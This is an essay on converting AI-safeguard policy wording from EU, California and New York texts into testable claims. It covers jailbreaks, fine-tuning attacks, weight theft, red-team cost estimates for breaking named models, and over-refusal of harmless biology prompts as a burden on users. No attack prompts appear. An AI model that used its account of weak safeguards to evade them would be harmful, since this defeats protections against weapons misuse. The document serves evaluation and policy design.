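# Turning policy language on AI safeguards into technical requirements that can be checked

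## What the policy texts demand, and the basic terms

An AI safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop people from using an AI model for serious harm, or to stop the model from doing serious harm itself. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, build several kinds. They train models to refuse some requests, screen inputs and outputs, keep hazardous material out of the training data, and limit who gets access. Since 2025 the European Union, California and New York have adopted laws or codes that touch on such measures. Most of the wording is general. Developers must have safeguards that are "appropriate" or "robust", or must describe how they judge whether their safeguards are "adequate", and they have to work out for themselves what would meet these standards.

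"Stronger than guardrails" is shorthand for a common demand about AI safeguards, though no AI law or code is known to contain those exact words. The phrase does not tell an engineer what to build, partly because people use "guardrail" for very different things. *What are AI guardrails?*, an IBM explainer by Krantz and Jonker (2025), includes policies, technical controls and monitoring. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, by Andrews, says legislators wanted "stronger guardrails on AI", meaning legal duties on companies. In the narrower sense that an engineer can use, a guardrail steers or blocks a capable model's behaviour but leaves the capability in place. *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, by Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, uses roughly this sense when it says that guardrails catch obviously bad outputs but do not amount to a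 strategy for managing risk.

### Training, release and attack

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, its weights, which determine what text the model produces in reply to a given text. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the prediction. The model picks up grammar, facts and skills this way, along with whatever hazardous knowledge the text contains. Developers then fine-tune the model, or train it further on a much smaller set of examples, so that it behaves like an assistant. This second stage includes refusal training, in which the developer adds examples where the right reply to a dangerous request is to decline.

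Refusal training changes how a model tends to behave but leaves most of its knowledge intact. Some developers therefore keep a "helpful-only" version, which has no refusal training, to measure what the model could do without safeguards.

How much an attacker can do depends largely on how the developer releases the model. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users reach the model through a chat window or a programming interface (API). The developer can add a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that labels requests or answers as allowed or blocked. It can also ban accounts and fix a weakness as soon as someone finds it. Some developers also sell a fine-tuning service, which lets customers submit training examples and use the altered model without receiving its weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run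 them on their own machines. The download does not include the safeguards the developer built around the model, and the developer cannot recall copies.

| Attacker access | What the attacker can change | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chat or programming interface | The wording of requests | Weights, classifiers, accounts, logs |
| Fine-tuning service | The wording, and part of the model's behaviour | Which training examples to accept, classifiers, accounts, logs |
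| Weights, downloaded or stolen | The model and all software around it | Nothing about that copy |

A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour with one technique, while a narrow one unlocks a single behaviour. A fine-tuning attack removes the model's refusals through further training. Someone who steals a hosted model's weights can use it as they would an open-weight model.

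### Measure 5.1 of the Code of Practice

The closest thing to a specification in these policy texts is one sentence in Measure 5.1 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025). The measure is in the Safety and Security chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts drafted for the most advanced models. It commits companies that sign to safety mitigations (the Code's term for safeguards) that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking. Signatories must also take into account how they release and distribute the model.

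The glossary makes this stricter than it first looks, because it defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires. Robustness under attack is therefore a compulsory part of being appropriate. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether a developer uses best practice, the state of the art or something newer still. "Best practice" is whatever providers of such models accept as best at the time, and "state of the art" is the forefront of research and technology that goes beyond best practice. According to the recitals, appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

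These standards change over time. A safeguard at the forefront in 2025 may be ordinary practice in 2026 and inadequate in 2027. Since best practice is defined as what providers accept, an industry that improves slowly would face a low minimum standard, with only the state-of-the-art recital to raise it.

Eight kinds of mitigation follow as examples:

1. Filtering and cleaning the training data.
2. Monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and outputs.
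3. Changing the model's behaviour, for instance by fine-tuning it to refuse certain requests or to answer them unhelpfully.
4. Staging access, for instance by limiting the API to vetted users, widening access gradually, or holding back the weights at first.
5. Giving other actors tools to reduce the risks that stem from the model.
6. Techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour.
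7. Techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), such as model identification, special communication protocols and incident monitoring.
8. Other emerging mitigations, such as making a model's written reasoning transparent, or defending against a model that subverts its other safeguards.

None of the eight is compulsory, and they differ a good deal in maturity. Input filtering is routine, while nobody has a high-assurance quantitative guarantee for the behaviour of a large language model in open use. Input and output filtering and refusal training are guardrails in the narrow sense. Data filtering could go further and keep a capability from forming, though the drafters' example is removing data that teaches bad habits, such as written reasoning that does not match how the model reached its answer. The list does not name two measures that researchers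 have developed for open-weight models: unlearning, which removes specific knowledge from a trained model, and training that makes safeguards resist later fine-tuning. A developer could bring in either as an emerging mitigation.

The Code does not quantify "sufficiently" with, for example, a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of hours of attack that a safeguard must withstand. The meaning has to be inferred from other provisions. Safety mitigations exist to make systemic risks "acceptable", and under Measure 4.1 each signatory defines and justifies its own criteria for what is acceptable. For the main risks, these criteria must be measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The signatory must also add a safety margin that allows for mitigations being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Subject to these constraints,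 a safeguard is sufficiently robust when it brings the risk within limits that the developer set.

The text describes the attacker a signatory must plan against for the theft of weights, but not for jailbreaks. For theft, signatories must plan against at least an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals, working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million and no prior access to the company. The nearest equivalent for jailbreaks is in the appendix on evaluations, which requires testers to match the skill of the misusers in the developer's own risk scenarios.

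There is a reasonable case for leaving the number out. Attack methods change within months, a threshold that suits biological weapons may not suit online manipulation, and the drafters ask for purposive interpretation because the technology moves so fast. The drawback is that two developers can both adhere to Measure 5.1 with safeguards of very different strength, and an outsider may be unable to tell whose are stronger. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes this problem for biological risks, where providers have considerable discretion and their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that their evaluations are hard to compare. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, complains more broadly that regulators are enforcing against definitions partly set by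 the companies. Martino Lena thinks companies should have to disclose that they are making a choice when they decide what "safe" means or when to stop testing.

In an appendix on sources of systemic risk, Samwald and colleagues also list "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", near entries for release strategy and model theft. Signatories draw on this list when they identify a model's risks. A developer whose refusal training is easy to remove should therefore count that as a source of risk, and cannot simply record the training as a safeguard. This matters most for open-weight models. The Code's separate commitment to secure weights against theft stops applying once a developer publishes them, but Measure 5.1, which names fine-tuning attacks, has no such exemption.

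### Whom the Code binds

The voluntary Code is backed by binding law. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). It does not specify how strong a mitigation must be. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, a company falls under these duties if it has used 10^25 operations of compute to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, grants a waiver. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code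 of Practice* (2025).

Signing the Code is one way to show compliance with Article 55. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, as Kodama and Chen note, and the list does not include DeepSeek or Alibaba, two large Chinese makers of open-weight models. So several of the companies whose models are most exposed to fine-tuning attacks have not signed up to the Code's most demanding language on those attacks.

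Under Article 55, a provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with a harmonised European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines suggesting that the provider could do this through a gap analysis, comparing its measures with those in the Code. It may then face more requests for information and for access to its models. Measure 5.1 is thus a reference point for non-signatories too. Even for signatories, the drafters state at the outset that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A future harmonised standard could supply the missing number, and compliance with it will carry a legal presumption of conformity, which the Code does not offer.

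### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it approaches ten topics. Three of them concern safeguards: applying mitigations, reviewing the "adequacy of mitigations" before deployment or extensive internal use, and using third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations".

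SB 53 does not define adequacy or effectiveness, and the ten topics do not include jailbreaks or fine-tuning attacks. The legislature left these out on purpose. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, and describes it as much narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

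Kodama and Chen point out that a developer's commitments in its framework are legally binding, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Because developers write the standard that the state enforces against them, they have a reason to write vaguely. A company that publishes a specific figure for how long its safeguards should hold out against skilled testers gives an attorney general something to check, while a competitor that promises "appropriate safeguards" risks very little. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk helps somewhat, since developers cannot simply overstate how well their safeguards work, but they can still be vague without saying anything false.

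The bill also narrows what a safeguard has to prevent. "Catastrophic risk" means, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or certain crimes carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form. A jailbreak that yields only textbook material would therefore probably fall outside it, which matters when counting safeguard failures under this law.

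New York's legislature passed something close to a real standard for how strong safeguards must be, but the state later withdrew it. As passed in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required developers to set out "reasonable protections and procedures" that, if properly carried out, would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act to Governor for Signature*. It also banned the deployment of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). "Reasonable" is vague too, but courts have long experience with the word, and the deployment ban would have let them rule on the outcome itself.

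The governor signed the act in December 2025 on condition of amendments, which became law on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments removed the deployment ban and the requirement for a yearly independent audit. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Large developers must now publish a frontier AI framework instead of the old safety protocol, with requirements that Cooley describes as copied from California. In January 2026, Kodama and Chen expected New York to want more detail than California does. In the official text from the New York State Senate, the duty opens with the same terms as California's, requiring developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework.

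The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It could still become the more demanding of the two state laws, because it gives a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules under the act, and California's law has no similar grant. It is unclear whether the office could use that power to set a minimum strength for safeguards; Cooley's example concerns additional reporting and publication.

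### Three readings of "stronger than guardrails"

None of these texts specifies which kind of strength the official wants. The phrase has at least three sensible readings, each requiring different engineering work.

On one reading, the official wants **the same kind of measure, but harder to defeat**. The developer keeps refusal training and classifiers and improves them until a jailbreak takes more skill, time or money, or works less often. Success is shown by a record of attacks that states who tried, with what access, for how long, and how often they still obtained the protected behaviour (the specific harmful help that the safeguard should prevent). This reading fits Measure 5.1 best, since being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" is a matter of degree. It makes most sense for hosted models, where the developer can keep repairing its defences.

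The official may instead want **a measure that removes the capability itself**. A model that retains the dangerous capability doesn't meet this demand, however reliably it refuses to use it. The developer has to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the training data or remove it from the model after training. Records of failed jailbreaks are weak evidence of removal, because a model can contain knowledge that no tester managed to extract. The relevant test is to disable the model's refusals and measure what it can do, including after someone has tried to train the knowledge back in. Removal can also hinder beneficial work, since knowledge that helps an attacker often helps a physician or a vaccine researcher. The Code acknowledges this when it praises targeted methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

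Or the official wants **a measure the user cannot switch off**, whether with a setting, an instruction or a round of fine-tuning. For a hosted model, a classifier on the developer's own servers qualifies, even if it lets many bad requests through. For an open-weight model, almost nothing qualifies, because the user controls the whole machine it runs on. A safeguard could survive there only if it were built into the weights in a way that resists retraining.

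A system can satisfy one of these readings and fail another, as two examples show. A hosted model that knows a great deal about pathogens but sits behind excellent classifiers does well on resistance to attack and on user control. It fails completely on capability, because a thief who copied the weights would get all of that knowledge. An open-weight model whose developer kept pathogen research out of the training data may do well on capability, at least until someone supplies the missing material, but it has no classifier to slow an attacker down and nothing that its users could not alter. If an official asked both companies for something "stronger than guardrails", each could confidently say that it had it.

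The Code is compatible with either reading, but its clause on release and distribution points toward a stricter requirement for models with published weights. For a hosted model, harder-to-defeat guardrails are a defensible answer to Measure 5.1, provided the weights stay secure. Once a developer publishes the weights, fine-tuning is the obvious attack, and ordinary refusal training offers little protection against it. If the model is capable enough to be dangerous, the developer has to remove the dangerous capability or find training that withstands tampering before publishing the weights, or else withhold them.

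## How to turn a phrase into a claim that can be tested

A developer can attach a number to a safeguard and still leave outsiders with very little to check. According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), Meta released its Muse Spark model with a claimed refusal rate of 98% for bioweapons requests. From that figure alone, outsiders can't tell which requests Meta used, whether the testers kept trying after a refusal, how skilled they were, or how many ordinary biology questions the model also refused.

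An evaluation result applies to one specified system tested under one specified procedure, according to the plan for a working group on biological evaluations from NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The system includes the model, the developer's standing instructions to it, any tools, and the safeguards in use during the test. The procedure covers the tasks, the evaluators' access and resources, the scoring, and the baseline for comparison. A change to any of these can change the result.

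### The parts of a testable claim

A claim about a safeguard is testable once it specifies seven things: the behaviour the safeguard covers, the attacker's access, the attacker's skill and budget, the highest attack success rate the developer will tolerate, the test set and its scoring rule, the burden on legitimate users, and the date or event after which someone must test again.

"Help with biological weapons" is too vague to serve as a protected behaviour, since it could mean anything from a textbook account of anthrax to laboratory instructions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the biosecurity research group SecureBio, sorts 542 test prompts written by 15 specialists into three groups, according to how a model should respond. The first group has 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens, which a model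 open to the public should refuse. Another 149 concern research with both beneficial and harmful uses, which a model should refuse for the public but answer for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some are deliberately borderline, and a model should always answer them. A developer could reasonably set different boundaries, as long as it states them.

An attacker's level of access determines which safeguards a test exercises. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the launch version of OpenAI's model refused outright to do a task about evading DNA order screening, while a helpful-only version succeeded on the large majority of attempts. The same model can also have different safeguards on different platforms. A GovAI report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, therefore recommends that developers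 report on each major deployment configuration instead of once per model.

Developers mostly describe the attacker's skill and budget in words. In the biological thresholds compared in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic refers to people with undergraduate science degrees for known weapons, and to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" for weapons that could do far more damage. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors". A tester can't tell from this wording how much to spend. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more definite description of a novice, who has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

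FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measures the strength of safeguards in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

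The tolerated success rate needs a unit. If a safeguard fails on 2% of requests and the failures are independent, someone who sends 50 different requests has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.98^50). Real failures are not independent, because a universal jailbreak can get many requests answered. A single answer may also be of little use to an attacker, since harm is unlikely to result from one prompt (*BioSecBench-Refusal*, 2026). So a claim should limit both the share of plain requests that get through and how much one persistent attacker can collect.

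The scoring rule matters too. BioTIER records whether the model refuses, which is quick to score but counts a vague or mistaken answer the same as a useful one. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). This score is closer to what an official cares about, but it requires expert graders and access to a helpful-only model.

If a claim doesn't limit how often a model may refuse legitimate requests, a developer can meet any safety figure by refusing all biology questions. Safety and usefulness conflict less than one might expect. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, 52 models refused from under 10% to almost 100% of the dangerous prompts, yet almost all of them answered almost every harmless prompt, and the lowest share answered was 75%. The most cautious models did refuse more harmless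 prompts, mostly those close to the line between harmless and dangerous. How much refusal is tolerable depends on the users, and *BioSecBench-Refusal* argues against holding an open consumer assistant to the same standard as a restricted platform for verified scientists.

Results also go out of date quickly. During the three months in which SecureBio finished its study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% because Google added blocking at the API level. Refusals by GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell over the same period. A claim therefore needs an expiry date and a list of events that would end it early.

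### The AI Security Institute's five principles

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) sets out a five-step procedure that produces most of these parts. The Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, drew on its own tests of systems such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The developer starts by **stating its safeguard requirements**. It can turn a rule from its usage policy, such as a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The Institute also encourages developers to name the attackers they have in mind and any assumptions they make. This step specifies the protected behaviour and the attacker's skill and budget, and it is the natural place to set the tolerated success rate. The Institute's example sets no rate, so on a literal reading a single successful attack breaks the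 requirement. Probably no widely used model could meet that standard.

Next, the developer **establishes a safeguards plan**. The Institute distinguishes system safeguards, which stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model; access safeguards, which keep attackers out entirely; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two effective over time. The plan helps to specify the attacker's access, because it shows which barriers the attacker will meet. It does not cover protecting the model from theft, so a developer needs a separate claim about attackers who have the weights.

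The developer then **documents evidence of sufficiency**. This step gives the claim its test set and scoring rule. The evidence can come from red-teaming (having skilled people attack the system), fixed sets of prompts, or automated attacks. The Institute wants third parties to gather the evidence or assess what the developer gathered.

A **plan for regular assessment** specifies the date or event that triggers the next test. For example, in February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Any developer that had tested its safeguards in January would have had good reason to test them again.

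Last, the developer **decides whether the evidence and the assessment plan are sufficient** and writes a justification, which the Institute would like outside parties to review. Clymer and colleagues wrote an example of one. This step compares the evidence with the tolerated success rate, so it doesn't work properly if the developer never chose that rate.

The Institute's summary of the five steps does not mention the burden on legitimate users. *Towards a Common Standard* would fill that gap by having developers report how often their safeguards block harmless prompts.

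The principles come with a template that lists concrete questions for developers to answer about their safeguards. The Institute calls it "lightweight" in the abstract of the full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. If several developers answered the same questions, outsiders could compare their safeguards more easily. But the requirement still comes from each developer's own framework or policy, and a vague policy can easily lead to a vague answer.

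### A worked example

The table turns the demand for "robust safeguards against help with biological weapons" into a testable claim, assuming the demand applies to a hosted model that anyone can use. The limits in the table are illustrative, and no law, code or developer is known to have adopted them.

| Part of the claim | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Protected behaviour | Specific help with obtaining, producing or releasing a biological weapon, on the topics of BioTIER's 249 most dangerous prompts |
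| Attacker access | The public chat window and programming interface, with the safeguards that ordinary customers meet; no fine-tuning and no weights |
| Skill and budget | A science graduate with no weapons experience, who has eight weeks and $10,000 to spend on getting past the safeguards |
| Highest tolerated success rate | 1% of plain requests; and none of 20 testers obtains more than 5 of 100 further requests, by any technique |
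| Test set and scoring rule | The 249 prompts, plus 100 requests that the developer has never seen; an answer counts as a success if independent biologists rate it at least half as useful as the helpful-only model's answer |
| Cost to legitimate users | The model refuses at most 2% of BioTIER's 144 harmless prompts |
| Next test | After six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model or its safeguards, or if anyone reports a universal jailbreak |

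The developer's claim now fails if three or more of the 249 dangerous prompts get useful answers, which exceeds the 1% limit, or if three or more of the 144 harmless prompts are refused, which exceeds the 2% limit. The budget is lower than the novice's $30,000 because a real attacker would also have to pay for materials and equipment.

Published results show roughly how demanding these limits are. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of safe prompts, which would meet the limit on refusing safe prompts. But it refused only 66% of high-risk prompts, so it would probably miss the 1% limit by a wide margin. The comparison is imperfect because SecureBio counted refusals without grading how useful the answers were, and OpenAI had then released the model only to selected organisations. On jailbreaks, the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggest that Claude Fable 5 and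 GPT-5.6 Sol would pass, since $14,000 is above the budget in the table. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably fail.

The claim covers only one kind of attacker, not a team of virologists with a million dollars or a thief who copies the weights. A developer that worries about those attackers needs further claims, with their own limits and tests.

### Why "stronger" gives only a partial ranking

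A requirement that a safeguard be stronger than the present one still needs all this detail, because safeguards cannot always be ranked on a single scale. Let *a* be a type of attacker, with a particular access, skill and budget, and let *f*(*S*, *a*) be the share of protected requests that this attacker gets past safeguard *S*. Then *S* is stronger than another safeguard *T* without qualification only if *f*(*S*, *a*) is no higher than *f*(*T*, *a*) for every type of attacker, and lower for at least one. If *S* does better against some attackers and *T* against others, neither is stronger overall, so "stronger than" is what mathematicians call a partial order.

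Whether a classifier or unlearning is the better safeguard can depend on the attacker. Suppose that a user of the interface can get answers to 2% of dangerous requests when a classifier protects the model, and to 20% when the model has undergone unlearning. The classifier is ten times better against this user. But if an attacker obtains the weights, the classifier remains on the developer's servers, and the failure rate is 100% once the attacker has removed the model's refusals. The unlearned model might still withhold some answers, with a failure rate of, say, 60% after the attacker has tried to retrain it. These four numbers are invented, and 60% may be too low for current unlearning methods, which Clymer and colleagues describe as fragile.

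To get a single ranking, the official has to decide how much each attacker matters. If a share *w* of the risk comes from people who hold the weights, the overall failure rate is 0.02(1 − *w*) + *w* for the classifier and 0.20(1 − *w*) + 0.60*w* for unlearning. The classifier is the better choice when *w* is below about 0.31, and unlearning is better above that. The share may be small for a hosted model with well-protected weights, but it is close to 1 for an open-weight model.

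Safeguards can be hard to rank even when access stays the same. GPT-5.6 Sol looks mediocre on BioTIER, where the best models refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts, but it was one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's tests. This is probably because the tests measure different things. BioTIER checks whether a model refuses plain questions on a wide range of topics, including dual-use research that OpenAI may have chosen to allow. FAR.AI measured how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards and obtain serious help with an attack. OpenAI and a critic could therefore cite different results and both be right.

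People who work on safeguards have mostly avoided a single ranking. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts biological safeguards by function in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). It makes no claim about the best combination, because measuring the safeguards' resilience to new attacks is still an active research area. *AI safety is not a model property* goes further and argues that a question about safety has no meaning without a specified context of use. *Towards a Common Standard* sketches composite "safeguard levels", but ties them to different types of attacker, which seems right.

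### Training to the test

Fixed numbers let developers train to the test. A developer that knows the prompts can tune its classifier to block them and their close variants, which raises the score with little gain in protection. A developer also has less reason to reach 0.1% if the law allows 1%. Vaguer wording such as "appropriate" still lets a regulator object to a model that passes every test but is plainly unsafe.

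Keeping test prompts private helps with the first problem. Scale Labs, which scores models on both risk and over-refusal, withholds some of its prompts to keep them out of training data. SecureBio shares BioTIER only on request, but developers can request it, so this does more to prevent misuse than to prevent training to the test. The worked example therefore adds 100 requests that the developer has never seen. Clymer and colleagues add a rule that the developer may not train on human testers' attacks, except through the same routine patching it applies to jailbreaks found in normal use. To keep developers from doing only enough to meet the limit, *Towards a Common Standard* recommends requirements that tighten as a model becomes more useful to an attacker.

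The main reply to the objection is that nobody can fail a requirement that has no numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises to deploy systems only if their safeguards "have proven effective in mitigating risks". The developer scored 10% for proof that its measures suffice, because it acknowledged the need for proof but supplied none. It is hard to see what test result could show that it had broken its promise. The lack of an agreed test also causes problems for officials. When they feared people could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, they "improvised", according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*.

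The reply is convincing about the limits and the scoring rule, and a regulator should publish both. But it gives no reason to publish the prompts or to drop the general duty, which covers whatever the test misses. A regulator could keep the prompts secret and replace them at each retest, so that a developer could pass reliably only by blocking the whole class of requests. This would be expensive, because the regulator would need a new set every few months, and BioTIER's 542 prompts took 15 specialists and three rounds of expert review.

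## What developers' published safety frameworks promise

A safety framework is a developer's public account of which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do once a model has them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. METR found that all twelve frameworks describe deployment safeguards, while nine set capability thresholds and nine give conditions for halting a deployment. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the twelve. The survey records which elements each framework has, but how much those elements require varies a good deal.

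The table compares the provisions on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still the latest version that Anthropic (2026) listed on 2 December. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it does not appear to have published a replacement. For Google DeepMind and xAI, the table uses the versions that METR surveyed, which the companies may have since replaced.

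| Part of the claim | Anthropic, v3.4 | OpenAI, v2 | Google DeepMind, v3.0 (September 2025) | xAI (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability that triggers safeguards | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using such weapons | "High": meaningful help for novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help for low to medium resourced actors that adds expected harm at severe scale | Benchmark results more than a described capability |
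| Standard for safeguards | Classifiers at least as robust as Anthropic's first ones, plus access controls and continual red-teaming | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Risk reduced to an acceptable level | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries |
| Attacker assumed | Individuals and relatively small teams | A novice with basic relevant training | Low to medium resourced actors | Not specified for this limit |
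| Tolerated success rate | None given | None given | None given | Under 5% |
| Evidence | A Risk Report every three to six months | Internal reports on capabilities and safeguards | A safety case | An internal benchmark |
| Who judges it | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body | xAI |
| May the standard drop if competitors do less? | The company's own plan holds regardless; its stricter recommendations do not bind it | Yes, under conditions | Possibly | No provision known |

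### How strong the promised safeguards are

OpenAI's standard is the hardest to fail. An appendix to the *Preparedness Framework* lists illustrative safeguards and ways to assess them, but the framework does not quantify "sufficiently minimize". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, approves of the directions for preventing misuse but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI also counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas California's law starts at about 50 deaths or serious injuries.

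Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as" its initial Constitutional Classifiers, the models it introduced to screen for dangerous requests and answers. In principle, an outsider could check this by running the same attacks on the old and new systems. But an old system gets easier to beat as attackers learn, so a new one could match it while stopping fewer real attacks than the old one did at launch. Anthropic says it also expects to meet a more ambitious standard, though it does not guarantee this. Meeting it would require a strong argument that the safeguards are hard to circumvent "reliably" and "sustainably" by jailbreaking.

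Anthropic's own plan falls further short of what it recommends for the industry at its next threshold, which covers models that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons. The attacker is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Anthropic recommends that the industry make safeguards strong enough that even such a team would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. For itself, it promises protections at least as strong as those for the lower threshold, so the guaranteed minimum stays the same even though the attacker is much stronger. It also promises to apply these protections to more kinds of use and to make policy recommendations for detecting such threats early.

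xAI is the exception in having a number that a test could contradict. As METR notes, xAI and a smaller company, Magic, rely much more on quantitative benchmarks than most. But a 5% limit is loose for a persistent attacker. With independent failures at just under that rate, 50 restricted queries would give about a 92% chance of at least one answer. xAI also chooses the queries. And a low answer rate on a fixed set tells outsiders little about determined attackers, since FAR.AI estimated that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 would cost under $300.

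None of the four appears to cap how often safeguards may block legitimate requests, so only commercial pressure limits over-refusal.

### Who judges the evidence

Anthropic's CEO and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, need to approve it only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

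Outside review is required when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review. It approves the reviewers, and neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

In one such outside review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could reach its own view because Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and a lot of other internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Five days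 later, in a securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The review covered automated research, so it is not evidence about how well Anthropic's classifiers stop weapons requests.

Anthropic has made another testable promise about its chemical and biological classifiers, outside the main policy. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in them by January 2027. The method had to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran between April and September. The goal has a defined comparison and a date, which the main policy mostly lacks. However, Anthropic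 assessed the result itself, and the goal covers how well the company finds jailbreaks, not how many remain. Roadmap goals are also public targets, not what Anthropic calls "hard commitments".

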